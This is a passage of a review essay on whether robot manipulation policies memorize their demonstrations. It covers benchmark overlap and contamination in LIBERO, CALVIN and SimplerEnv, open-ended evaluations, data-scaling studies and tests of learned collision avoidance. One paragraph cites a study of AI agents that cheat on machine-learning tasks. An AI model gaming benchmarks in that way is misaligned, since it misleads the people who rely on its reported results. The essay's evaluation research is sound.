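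Average success often kept improving during this phase. Sun and colleagues explain this with a second measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Suppose an early version of a policy succeeds half the time from each of two positions, and a later version always succeeds from the first but only 10% of the time from the second. Average success rises from 50% to 55%, but average pass@10 falls from 99.9% to about 83% because the later version usually fails from the second position.

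Held-out demonstrations can reveal memorization if the tester samples many actions at each observation and looks at the spread of errors instead of the average. As Sun and colleagues trained their policies, the samples closest to the expert's action began to get worse while typical samples were still improving. They used this pattern to decide when to stop training a policy for a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Over 20 starting positions, the policy after 46 passes through the training data (epochs) beat the policy after 200 by 10 points on single attempts and by 20 points on pass@5, which counts at least one success in five attempts.

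## Are robot benchmarks contaminated?

Researchers call a language-model benchmark contaminated when its test questions or answers have leaked into the training data, so that a model can score well by remembering them. Such leaks can be hard to find. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that cheat on machine-learning tasks, a search for matching text misses paraphrased test questions, and a dataset derived from a benchmark can add the benchmark's content to the training data without any exact copy.

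In robotics, the overlap is usually public and deliberate. Zhou and colleagues describe a task by its instruction l, surroundings W, objects O, starting layout R₀ and success condition G. A LIBERO test task differs from its training task only in R₀, and only slightly:

l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G, R₀′ ≈ R₀

LIBERO tests robots on tasks they have learned, which suits its original purpose, research on lifelong learning. Nothing has leaked, so LIBERO isn't contaminated in the language-model sense, but its scores have the same weakness, because a policy can earn them by remembering. This becomes a problem when people treat the scores as evidence of general skill. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers routinely do so, and they count 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

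### Where tests and training data overlap

The most basic overlap between training and testing is in the tasks and layouts. To measure how much this overlap helps, Jiang and colleagues trained a deliberately limited policy with 90 million parameters and no robot pretraining. It can't read instructions on these benchmarks. On LIBERO it gets a task number instead, so it can't follow a new instruction.

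| Benchmark | Limited policy | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |

RoboTwin 2.0 (tasks for two arms) and RoboCasa (kitchen tasks) vary the objects and scenes much more than LIBERO does, and the limited policy falls far behind on those benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that people can pass by memorizing the answer key. Passing such a test is no evidence that someone can drive, although many who pass drive well.

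Overlap can also come from fixed, public starting states, which developers could fit their policies to over time. This doesn't seem to have happened on LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues generated new starting states by the official method and ran three strong policies, including π0.5, for 10,000 rollouts each. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point.

The evidence is less clear for CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot attempts chains of five tasks. The blocks start in many poses in the training data but always in the same poses in the test. When Jiang and colleagues drew the test poses from the training range instead, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. Two older policies fell from 3.24 to 2.50 and from 2.37 to 1.87. Jiang and colleagues call this overfitting, since the new poses are within the range the policies trained on. But the fixed poses may be easier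 than most. The three policies' scores fell by similar proportions (25%, 23% and 21%), which is roughly what we would expect if the new poses were harder for all policies.

Developers can also choose checkpoints or settings by their test scores. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so Jiang and colleagues did this openly with their limited policy, reporting the best of several checkpoints on each suite. Its average was 97.6%, compared with 95.1% for the last checkpoint. On LIBERO-Goal the difference was four points, which is more than chance would usually produce in 500 rollouts, so the selection probably found a network that really was better at this test. Such a gain matters on a leaderboard where the top scores are so close. Jiang and colleagues could establish from published averages that a claimed improvement was statistically significant in only 19.8% of LIBERO comparisons. (Many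 of the others may be real, but the averages can't settle it.)

Training data can also overlap with the test when they come from the test rooms or contain the test objects. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this on purpose in one part of a large real-robot test. For each of 20 tasks, operators recorded 100 demonstrations at the evaluation site with the same robot, and the researchers fine-tuned five VLAs on them. π0.5 then succeeded in 84% of attempts on a Franka arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot.

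It is harder to establish whether a VLA's pretraining data include the test site. Many policies learn from DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that DROID's coverage is so opaque that a tester can hardly guarantee a scene is absent from it. A policy trained on DROID may therefore have seen the test site, but this is weaker evidence of contamination than a documented leak.

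A policy can score high on SimplerEnv by training on demonstrations that nearly match the tests. The benchmark simulates a real robot setup, and policies usually train on real demonstrations, so a high score looks like successful transfer from real data to simulation. But the rules don't restrict the training data. For each of four tasks, Jiang and colleagues generated 120 demonstrations in the simulator, five around each of the 24 official starting states, with the objects shifted by only a few millimeters. They trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task, and together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 tests. The reported result for X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters and broad pretraining, is 92 of 96, so the scores alone can't show which system generalized.

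### Training on variants of the test

After finding that VLAs failed when the camera or the scene changed, Fei and colleagues built a training set with the same software that generates LIBERO-Plus. They re-executed LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and kept the successful runs, which gave them more than 20,000 trajectories. They avoided exact copies of the test through changes such as different textures and camera angles 5° away from the test angles. Fine-tuning a version of OpenVLA-OFT on this set raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.6%.

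| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |

Fei and colleagues see training on varied examples as a remedy. Robots will encounter different cameras and lighting in use, and such training is the usual way to prepare a network for them. No test scene was in the training set, so the policy still had to handle new cases.

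The SimplerEnv result is a reason for doubt. The training and test scenes come from the same generator and vary in the same ways, so the test again covers only small differences from the training data. For example, a policy trained with a camera 5° away from the test camera no longer faces an unfamiliar viewpoint.

I think both descriptions are accurate, but they support different claims. The 79.6% is good evidence that the policy copes with this range of changes and poor evidence that it would cope with kinds it hadn't trained on. Every trajectory in the new data repeats recorded actions, so the policy mainly learned to recognize more situations in which an old movement works. In the table, its camera score rose by 37 points. Its score on new starting poses, which require a different path and weren't in the new data, rose by only about 9 points, to 30.3%. The new data also had no moved targets,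 because Fei and colleagues considered automatically generated movements for them too unreliable.

Singh and Kanjilal did generate movements for moved objects, producing 132,610 training trajectories from LIBERO's demonstrations. They cut each demonstration into phases, such as grasping or placing, and moved each phase along with the object it concerns:

T̃ₑ = T̃ₒ Tₒ⁻¹ Tₑ

Here Tₑ and Tₒ are the recorded poses of the gripper and the object, and the tilde marks the new poses. If the gripper closed 3 cm above the middle of a bowl in the recording, it closes 3 cm above the middle of the bowl in its new position.

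Their policy scored 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, where the best published VLA scored 0.53. They say they took no layouts or instructions from LIBERO-PRO and never deliberately swapped objects, as its position test does. But objects placed at random can land in a swapped layout, and their rules moved tasks into all of LIBERO's environments, including the one LIBERO-PRO's environment test uses. The policy had therefore trained on the kinds of change LIBERO-PRO tests.

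Singh and Kanjilal's policy had learned more than a larger set of fixed movements. When they gave it shuffled object positions and left the camera images unchanged, its success in LIBERO's original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The shuffling wouldn't have affected a policy that recalled movements from the images. But Singh and Kanjilal didn't vary the objects' colors or textures in training, and on LIBERO-Long with altered objects their policy succeeded in 45% of rollouts, compared with 92% for π0.5.

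A leaderboard could accommodate both views by listing policies trained on generated variants separately from policies trained only on the original demonstrations.

### How an average can mislead

OpenVLA has a total of 0.52 on LIBERO-PRO, which sounds like success on half of a hard test. The total averages 20 cells, one for each of five kinds of change in each of four suites. OpenVLA scored zero in all eight cells where objects trade places or the task changes. The total comes entirely from the other 12:

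(3.72 + 3.89 + 2.72 + 0 + 0) / 20 ≈ 0.52

The numbers in parentheses are its summed success rates for changed objects, wording, environments, positions and tasks. The recorded movement should still work for the first three. A policy that recognized every such scene and never made a new movement could therefore reach 0.60, more than any VLA on the leaderboard that Singh and Kanjilal compared theirs with. (The limit is somewhat lower if the environment change also moves objects, as it sometimes does.)

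The total also hides differences between policies. π0.5 has a total of 0.53, almost the same as OpenVLA, but π0.5 did better when objects traded places and worse in new environments. The leaderboard has no environment results for three other models, so their totals average only 16 cells and aren't comparable with the rest.

LIBERO-Plus has a similar problem. Of its 10,030 tests, 6,955 change only the camera, instruction wording, lighting, background or image noise, so the demonstrated movement still works. A policy that passed all of these tests and failed the rest would score 69%, about what OpenVLA-OFT scored. To be useful as evidence about memorization, a benchmark needs to report one average for changes that leave the demonstrated movement valid and another for changes that don't.

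### Tests that are harder to prepare for

One way to prevent overlap is to have no fixed test. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators at seven universities to invent tasks with whatever objects and scenes they had. For each task, an evaluator ran two policies one after the other, without knowing which was which, and recorded the better one. The researchers combined 612 such comparisons into a ranking of seven policies.

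RoboArena's ranking matched a reference ranking more closely than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did. The comparison somewhat favors RoboArena because the reference came from running all seven policies on RoboArena's own tasks. Atreya and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluators who choose tasks freely can't isolate the effect of one change, such as a moved object. New tasks may also resemble the training data, since the policies had trained on DROID, which uses the same type of robot, and evaluators may pick familiar kinds of task.

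RoboColosseum extended this approach to four kinds of robot and 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. In 5,699 comparisons made from September 17 to October 28, 2026, no system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any task category. Three of the eight systems were general-purpose language models controlling the robot, and they did about as well as the VLAs.

Familiarity may not explain all of the striking contrast with π0.5's 84% and 93.6% after fine-tuning at the test site, because evaluators in the open part of the study could also set very hard tasks. Success there was 30.7% on tasks they rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. These systems usually failed even on the easier tasks, but we can't tell how much of that was due to unfamiliar scenes.

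The ranking of the policies changed too. MolmoAct2 was the best VLA in every category of the open part, while GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 led after fine-tuning. MolmoAct2 may have had an advantage in the open part because two of the three datasets used to prepare the VLAs came from its developers. This kind of evaluation is also expensive, as Nguyen and colleagues employ up to 30 full-time operators.

Generated scenes cost less and allow controlled changes. MESA, a simulated benchmark, gives every demonstration and every test its own scene and surrounding objects. Each scene allows several tasks, so the policy has to use the instruction. Wilcox and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on about 7,000 demonstrations for each type of robot and held back certain positions, objects and combinations for testing. The table gives results for π0.5, the best of the seven, and for GPT-6.1-Sol, a language model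 that controlled the two-armed robot without training on the demonstrations.

| What is new in the test | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms | GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the surrounding objects and layout | 62.8% | 68.7% | 41.2% |
| Where the target is, or which arm must act | 68.6% | 70.5% | 41.8% |
| The particular object | 55.4% | 48.1% | 43.9% |
| The combination of subtasks | 46.7% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
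| The kind of object | 26.4% | 18.6% | 52.4% |

The rows contain different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. The last row is more informative because π0.5 did much worse with new kinds of object, while GPT-6.1-Sol did no worse than in the other rows. The tasks were evidently not too hard, and π0.5's low score probably reflects its training data.

Wilcox and colleagues also measured how often a policy completed the wrong task. Their language-following rate is L = S / (S + D), where S is the rate of success and D is the rate of completing some other task that the scene allows. With one arm and new kinds of object, π0.5 had S = 26.4% and L = 44.1%, which implies that it completed the wrong task in about 33% of rollouts.

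In the second row, the one-armed robot's targets were in one half of the table during training and in the other half during testing. π0.5 succeeded in 68.6% of these tests, even though it did so poorly when objects traded places in LIBERO. Its failures in LIBERO may therefore depend as much on the benchmark's demonstrations as on the model. Wilcox and colleagues similarly criticize LIBERO's successors for changing the test but keeping training data that encourage overfitting.

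MESA has its own limits. Most of its tasks are picking and placing or simple opening and closing. It holds objects out of its own training set, but a VLA's pretraining data may include similar ones. MESA's rankings broadly agree with RoboArena's, but that comparison covers only five methods. And because the generator is public, a developer could use it to train on the held-out conditions unless the rules forbid it.

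Some benchmarks specify how far each test is from the training data. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) has 50 real scenes within the range of its demonstrations and 40 at controlled distances beyond it. *ManipScope* (2026) links each of its 48 scenes to the training task it derives from and grades the scenes on three levels by how many changes and constraints they combine. These grades are judgments rather than measurements of difficulty, since an awkwardly shaped object can make a small change hard.

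Jiang and colleagues propose that benchmarks either restrict the training data or require developers to report how similar their data are to the test. They prefer tests with many different objects and scenes to tests that are hard only because they differ from the usual training data, since anyone can remove that difference by recording new data.

### What tests on familiar tasks are good for

A test that repeats the training tasks is still useful for finding bugs and for comparing a policy with its earlier versions, as Jiang and colleagues point out. It also provides the baseline for a perturbation test. If a policy fails with the cup in its usual place, its failure with the cup elsewhere isn't evidence of memorization.

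Some robots only need to do the task they were trained on. A factory that needs an arm to load the same part into the same machine all day should test it on exactly that, and it may not matter whether the arm replays movements from its demonstrations.

Low scores on familiar tasks are also easier to interpret than high ones. RoboColosseum included five tasks for a humanoid robot, with 100 demonstrations of each from the test site. None of the VLAs completed any of these tasks even once, though they satisfied between 13% and 23% of the intermediate criteria on average. Unfamiliar surroundings can't explain that result, so the policies must have failed to learn the tasks well enough even where they had been demonstrated.

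## Does memorization fade with more and more varied data?

Most of the policies that seemed to recall their demonstrations were trained on narrow data, such as 30 cups on one table or 50 nearly identical layouts per LIBERO task. In Chew Chia and colleagues' artificial task, copying almost disappeared with 100,000 training pairs. The much larger and more varied datasets behind recent VLAs might have the same effect on real robots.

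More data could make a policy succeed in more places, and it could also make the policy copy less. The large studies mostly measure success, which is much easier to measure than copying. But a policy trained on demonstrations from a hundred kitchens may succeed in a new one because a movement it copies from them also works there.

### More rooms or more demonstrations?

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports the most systematic measurements, based on over 40,000 demonstrations recorded with a hand-held gripper and more than 15,000 rollouts on real robots. The researchers trained diffusion policies for two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In their main experiment, they recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each. They trained policies on subsets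 of these recordings and tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers gave points for each step of the task, with a perfect score of 1.

The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − S = βMᵅ

S is the score, M is the number of place-object pairs in the training data, and β and α are fitted constants, with α negative. For the mouse task, the fit predicts that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs. The measured score with 32 pairs was 0.933. These figures imply an α of about −0.5, so four times as many pairs would halve the gap to a perfect score. The prediction extrapolates a long way from six data points, and the formula has no term for errors that more data can't remove.

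Adding demonstrations in the same places helped much less. Scores leveled off at 50 demonstrations per pair (400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32). The researchers then used this approach for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in new places with new objects.

These results rule out open-loop replay in fixed coordinates, at least for pouring, because the bottle's position on the table was random. They also show that the policies didn't depend on the appearance of one room. They are weaker evidence against recall, since pouring from one bottle is much like pouring from another. A policy could find the bottle and then reuse a recorded pour, as Di Palo and Johns's system does by design.

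The researchers also varied the network, and the results suggest the policies were limited mainly by perception. On the pouring task, a policy with a pretrained image encoder scored 0.90, while the same design trained from scratch scored 0.03. Larger encoders raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then 0.90. Enlarging the part that generates movements made little difference (scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83). To see whether copying also declined, a tester could compare the policies trained in 1, 8 and 32 places with a nearest-neighbor policy that uses the same encoder.

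### Pretraining on hundreds of tasks

A large behavior model is a policy that learns many tasks from one big collection of demonstrations. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025, published in *Science Robotics* in 2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute tested how much pretraining on many tasks helps. They pretrained diffusion policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 of the team's own tasks, and then fine-tuned them on single tasks. They compared these policies with others of the same design trained only on the target task.

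The tests were unusually careful. In 1,800 real-world trials, the evaluators didn't know which policy was running, the order was random, and each policy started from the same scene. For each task and condition, each policy had 50 real rollouts and usually 200 in simulation.

Of 16 simulated tasks in the pretraining data, the policies that were pretrained and then fine-tuned did significantly better than the single-task policies on 3 under ordinary conditions and on 10 under changed conditions. We would expect this if varied training makes a policy less dependent on the exact scenes in its demonstrations. Both kinds of policy still succeeded less often on most tasks when conditions changed.

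The study also tested "unseen" tasks, meaning tasks that were absent from pretraining but that the policies then learned from new demonstrations. Pretrained policies learned these tasks from less data. In a real-robot test of setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy given 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy given all of them. This is useful, but a policy could need fewer demonstrations and still memorize them.

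The team also varied the amount of pretraining data, using a quarter, half or all of its own tasks, and then adding public data. With each increase, policies fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations completed more steps of the unseen tasks. More tasks also meant more hours of data, so this experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

The study's statistics don't cover differences between training runs, which can be large. On one familiar task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded only 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of 200 rollouts the robot never left its starting pose.

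### What counts as an unseen home?

When Physical Intelligence announced π0.5, it acknowledged that researchers were testing recent VLAs, including its own π0, in places that closely matched the training data. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues tested the new model in three homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. The score gave partial credit, so putting away half the dishes earned about 50%. They report consistent success in all three homes by this measure.

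The rooms, furniture and individual objects were new, but the training data already covered these kinds of task. It included about 400 hours of mobile robots cleaning and tidying in about 100 homes.

Black and colleagues then varied the number of places in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Performance in mock homes generally improved with more places, and since the number of samples was fixed, having more data can't explain the improvement. The policy trained on data from 104 places also did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. If π0.5 depended mainly on recordings of particular rooms, the second policy should have done better.

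Policies trained without the recordings from other robots and the other pretraining data performed much worse, even one that had trained in the test homes.

This is good evidence that variety reduces dependence on familiar places. On LIBERO, however, π0.5's success fell steeply as the target moved farther from its usual place. That version had been fine-tuned on 50 nearly identical layouts per task. Narrow fine-tuning may have brought the dependence back, which would reconcile the two results, though the two versions faced different tests.

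In April 2026, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms, with 14 sequences of three to six instructions. The model followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 did. They acknowledge that their training data are too broad for them to easily measure how new an instruction is, so they also designed tasks that contradict the data.

In the demonstrations, the robot always put trash in a trash bin and dishes in a separate dish bin. When the researchers asked for the opposite, π0.7 did much better than its predecessors. In another test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, while the demonstrations only showed the reverse. For this task, π0.7 needed generated pictures of the intended result of each step as well as the instruction, so some of its success came from the separate image model that produced them.

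A stronger test of new movements used a pair of large industrial arms on which nobody had recorded laundry folding. π0.7 succeeded in folding shirts with them in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with these arms, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts by remote control. The operators who recorded folding on smaller arms often tilted the gripper as it approached the cloth, but π0.7 approached vertically on the large arms, so it didn't just copy the recorded movement. It may have combined knowledge of folding with grasps from other tasks, because the training data included other tasks on the large arms.

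Physical Intelligence also asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Ai and colleagues later searched the training data for similar episodes and found two in which a robot closes an air fryer, as well as some data in the public DROID collection. They describe these as quite different from what the robot did. With only the overall instruction, π0.7 completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. The model seems to have recombined familiar skills while a person supplied the plan. The search can't rule out a closer episode, because the dataset is too large to inspect completely.

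The best evidence that variety itself matters comes from comparing two smaller training sets, one without the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks and the other without a random 20%. Removing the varied data hurt performance much more on short tasks that π0.7 had no demonstrations for. The two sets were the same size, so the difference must come from what they contained.

The same question of what was new to the robot applies to company announcements, such as the one for Gemini Robotics 2.5. A high success rate in a customer's factory shows that a robot is useful there, but readers can't tell whether it also shows generalization unless the company discloses whether the robot was trained on demonstrations of that task, with those parts, at that site.

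### Long training on varied data

The effect of training for too long persists even when the data is varied. Sun and colleagues pretrained π0.5 on 65 simulated kitchen tasks from *RoboCasa365* (2026), a benchmark with 365 tasks in 2,500 kitchens, using 100 demonstrations per task. As in the single-task experiments, average success held up or kept improving late in training, but the policy stopped succeeding from hard starting positions where it had occasionally succeeded.

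The direct evidence that later checkpoints fit the recordings they were trained on more closely comes from a single task with 200 demonstrations. For the 65-task policy, the researchers measured only this loss of coverage, which could have other causes. Varied data didn't prevent the loss, but we don't know whether the policy was copying.

Lost coverage matters when developers keep training a policy on its own successful attempts. Sun and colleagues collected equal numbers of attempts from an earlier checkpoint and the final checkpoint of the same run. The two checkpoints had similar average success rates, but the final one's successes covered fewer starting positions. The researchers separately added each checkpoint's successes to the original data and trained new policies. On a simulated threading task, the new policy succeeded in 37.1% of attempts when the added successes came from the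 earlier checkpoint and 32.1% when they came from the final one. On a mug task, the rates were 55.8% and 50.2%.

The researchers also trained a generative model to produce more pairs of observations and actions. Policies trained with these pairs kept more of their coverage late in training, without losing average success. Generated data can therefore partly replace new recordings, at least in simulation.

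### A policy that receives object positions

Singh and Kanjilal changed both the training data and the policy's inputs. In nearly all of their 132,610 rearranged trajectories, the objects are in different positions from the original LIBERO layout, so a path memorized for that layout would rarely work. A separate vision network converts the main camera image into a list of objects and their positions, with a typical error under 3 mm. The action network receives this list, a compressed version of the wrist camera's view, a short code for the whole image, and another for the instruction.

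On LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects or changed tasks, the policy averaged 55%. The best VLA on the leaderboard averaged 11%, although π0.5 reached about 27% when re-evaluated with correct instructions. The policy scored 95% on LIBERO-Object but averaged only 42% across the other three suites. On the changed tasks of LIBERO-Goal it scored 20%, no better than π0.5 with the correct instructions, so varied layouts evidently don't teach a policy to follow every new instruction.

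In Singh and Kanjilal's shuffle test, each object received the position and orientation of the next one on the list. They also tried removing inputs altogether, and repeated every test with swapped objects, using 200 rollouts per condition on LIBERO-Object:

| Input to the policy | Original layouts | Swapped layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Object positions shuffled | 21.5% | 3% |
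| Object list removed | 96.5% | 69% |
| Wrist-camera code removed | 94% | 78% |

The listed positions strongly influence the movement, since false ones lowered performance in the original layouts even though the images were correct and a stored movement would still have worked. The policy did as well in these layouts without a list as with a correct one, so the failures came from wrong positions rather than missing ones. This control is only partial, because training had sometimes omitted the list but had never paired it with contradictory images. Some failures may therefore come from the contradiction itself. Recording where the gripper went would show how often it reached for the false position.

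Singh and Kanjilal conclude that the policy computes its actions from the object list and doesn't recall them. Its dependence on the object list is well supported, at least on LIBERO-Object, but that doesn't rule out recall, because a lookup table indexed by object positions would also fail if given the wrong positions. With so many rearranged trajectories in the training data, a stored layout might often be close enough to the current one for a copied or lightly blended movement to work. The shuffle shows which input controls the movement, but not how the network turns that input into actions. A nearest-neighbor policy with the same object list and training data would be a good comparison.

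It also isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the data rather than the list, because the researchers always trained with both. When they removed the list after training, the policy still succeeded in 69% of rollouts with swapped objects, compared with 19.5% for π0.5 in the same setup. This suggests that the varied data account for much of the improvement, though a policy trained without the list might perform differently. All the results come from one training run in simulation, where the vision network could learn from exact object positions that a real robot would have to get some other way.

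### Robots that don't imitate

Some recent systems have no robot demonstrations to copy, so their failures are a useful contrast. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with an open 27-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. At each step, the model receives camera images, writes a chain of reasoning and outputs the gripper's next position. Standard control software then moves the arm there.

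They trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and doesn't prescribe a movement. The model makes several attempts from the same starting state, and attempt i receives the weight

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the outputs in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

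This raised the model's success on LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%, still far below π0.5's 97%. But on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks in familiar scenes, the model succeeded in 57.4% of rollouts. Tang and colleagues contrast this with 0.75% for π0.5, a leaderboard figure that may come from runs with the wrong instructions. Even using the fairer, re-evaluated figure of 26%, π0.5's success rate fell by about 71 points on the new tasks, while the reasoning model's fell by only 17.

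The reasoning model's failures are also spread more evenly than π0.5's. It fails fairly often everywhere, including on the ordinary tasks, while π0.5 fails mostly where its familiar movement is wrong. The reasoning model averaged 62.1% over four kinds of change, which works out to about 64% on swapped, restyled and reworded tasks taken together. New tasks were only slightly harder for it than those.

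A model can also memorize through reinforcement learning, for example by learning where objects usually are in the tasks it practices. This probably doesn't explain most of the results, because the model also improved on tasks it hadn't practiced. Training on other tasks raised its success rate on LIBERO-Long from 0.4% to 39.0%. After further practice on two tasks in another simulator, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials (60%, interval 42–75%) on a real two-armed robot it had never controlled. The untrained model failed every trial.

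Other systems use a language model to write a control program. According to Singh and Kanjilal, ASPIRE nearly reaches full success on LIBERO-PRO's moved-object and changed-task tests with its strongest language model. It writes a separate program for each task and debugs it on practice layouts, which takes the best language models about an hour and $12 to $18 per task. It also receives depth measurements and object outlines, and runs on its own test layouts, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of VLAs.

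Writing code doesn't guarantee this kind of success. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, who train the action part of a VLA before adding instructions, the code-writing system CaP-X averaged 20% success with moved objects and 16% on changed tasks across three LIBERO-PRO suites, while their own best policy, which learned by imitation, averaged 32% and 33%.

In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a short control program, the robot runs it for 50 steps, and the model then rewrites the program after receiving new images. This system completed 20 of 57 simulated tasks, compared with 2 of 57 when the model wrote the program only once. The program reacts to new sensor readings in both cases, so the gain comes from revising its logic.

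In typical failures, the gripper closed a centimeter short, hit the object on the way in or let it slip. In 27.3% of failed grasps, a later version of the program approached the object again and lifted it. These failures look quite different from a clean grasp at a place where the object used to stand. But the simulator gave the program the objects' exact positions, so the tests largely excluded the errors a real robot would also make in finding them.

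## Can a safety behavior be a memorized one?

A robot that goes around an obstacle, slows near a hand or declines a dangerous instruction during testing may be responding to the danger, or it may be repeating what an operator did in its demonstrations. If it is repeating demonstrations, it will pass tests that resemble them but may not behave safely when the obstacle, hand or wording is different.

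### A box in the way

Suppose a robot carries parts across a table, and in all 50 demonstrations a box 10 cm wide stands on the direct path. The operator always goes around it on the left, with the center of the gripper passing 12 cm from the center of the box. The gripper is 8 cm wide, so the gap between them is 12 − 5 − 4 = 3 cm. If the policy only repeats this detour, moving the box has the following effect:

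| Position of the box | Gap on the recorded detour |
|---|---|
| 6 cm to the right | 9 cm |
| Original position | 3 cm |
| 2 cm to the left | 1 cm |
| 6 cm to the left | Collision |

A policy that repeats the recorded detour will hit the box only if the box is moved more than 3 cm to the left. If a tester moves the box a random distance of up to 6 cm to either side, the policy will still miss it 75% of the time. A better test puts the box on the recorded detour and leaves another path open. If the arm follows the old detour into the box, the policy is probably recalling. If the arm finds the other path, the policy is doing more than repeating the detour.

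Stopping for a hand is harder to test because a stop looks much the same in any situation. Suppose that in the demonstrations an assistant in a gray glove always reached in from the right, and the operator stopped the robot each time. The tester should try a bare hand from the left, which should stop the robot, and an empty glove lying clear of the arm's path, which shouldn't. A policy that stops because of the glove will fail both tests.

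The command format also matters. If actions are changes in position, a recalled stop is a command of zero, which works anywhere. If actions are joint targets, as in ALOHA, a recalled stop contains the posture the arm had in the recording. An arm in a different posture would first move there, possibly toward the hand. (This follows from the format of the commands, not from an experiment.)

Even a policy that recognizes every hand can respond to one only when it starts a new action chunk. π0.7 starts a new chunk every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and a hand moving at one meter per second travels 30 or 50 cm in that time.

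### Collisions with added obstacles

Most of the evidence on collisions comes from policies that had few obstacles in their demonstrations. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a benchmark called SafeLIBERO by adding everyday objects to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target or in the arm's path. In 1,600 episodes, π0.5 completed the task 57.8% of the time but avoided all collisions only 17.1% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT avoided them in about 11% of episodes, going by its results on the four suites. (The paper gives an average of 5.7%, which doesn't match those results.)

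A collision doesn't end an episode, so a policy can knock something over and still succeed. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a revised collision detection method. π0.5 completed 49.1% of episodes and avoided collisions in 23.1%, but it did both in only 18.3%, so about 63% of its successes included a collision. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns that success rates can also hide excessive force and disturbed objects.

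Navigation has a similar problem. According to *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), 38.5% to 56.8% of successful episodes included contact, depending on which of six agents was navigating. The usual simulator setting lets an agent slide along an obstacle. When obstacles blocked forward motion instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

Objects rarely get in the arm's way in LIBERO, as Hu and colleagues note, so π0.5 had little avoidance to memorize. These results therefore don't show that policies memorize avoidance, but they do show that a policy can perform well on ordinary tasks without avoiding collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues illustrate this on a real arm with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, all without obstacles. In a cluttered scene, the robot completed the task but hit several objects on the way. A policy that repeats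 its usual path would do this, but so would one that plans a new path and ignores obstacles.

### When the demonstrations include avoidance

The closest test of a learned safety behavior is *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A motion planner generated collision-free demonstrations from a few key poses specified by people. After human screening, 19,664 demonstrations remained, covering 40 tasks. In these tasks the robot has to grasp objects in a safe place, interact with a person, avoid obstacles on the table, or avoid a hand that is holding something.

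The benchmark excludes the hardest level of each kind of task from training. This level has obstacles with new shapes, hands in new postures, objects in new orientations and reworded instructions. Cui and colleagues evaluated eight VLAs and concluded that varied training leads to safer movements, but that the policies still often fail because they choose poor paths or misinterpret what the task requires.

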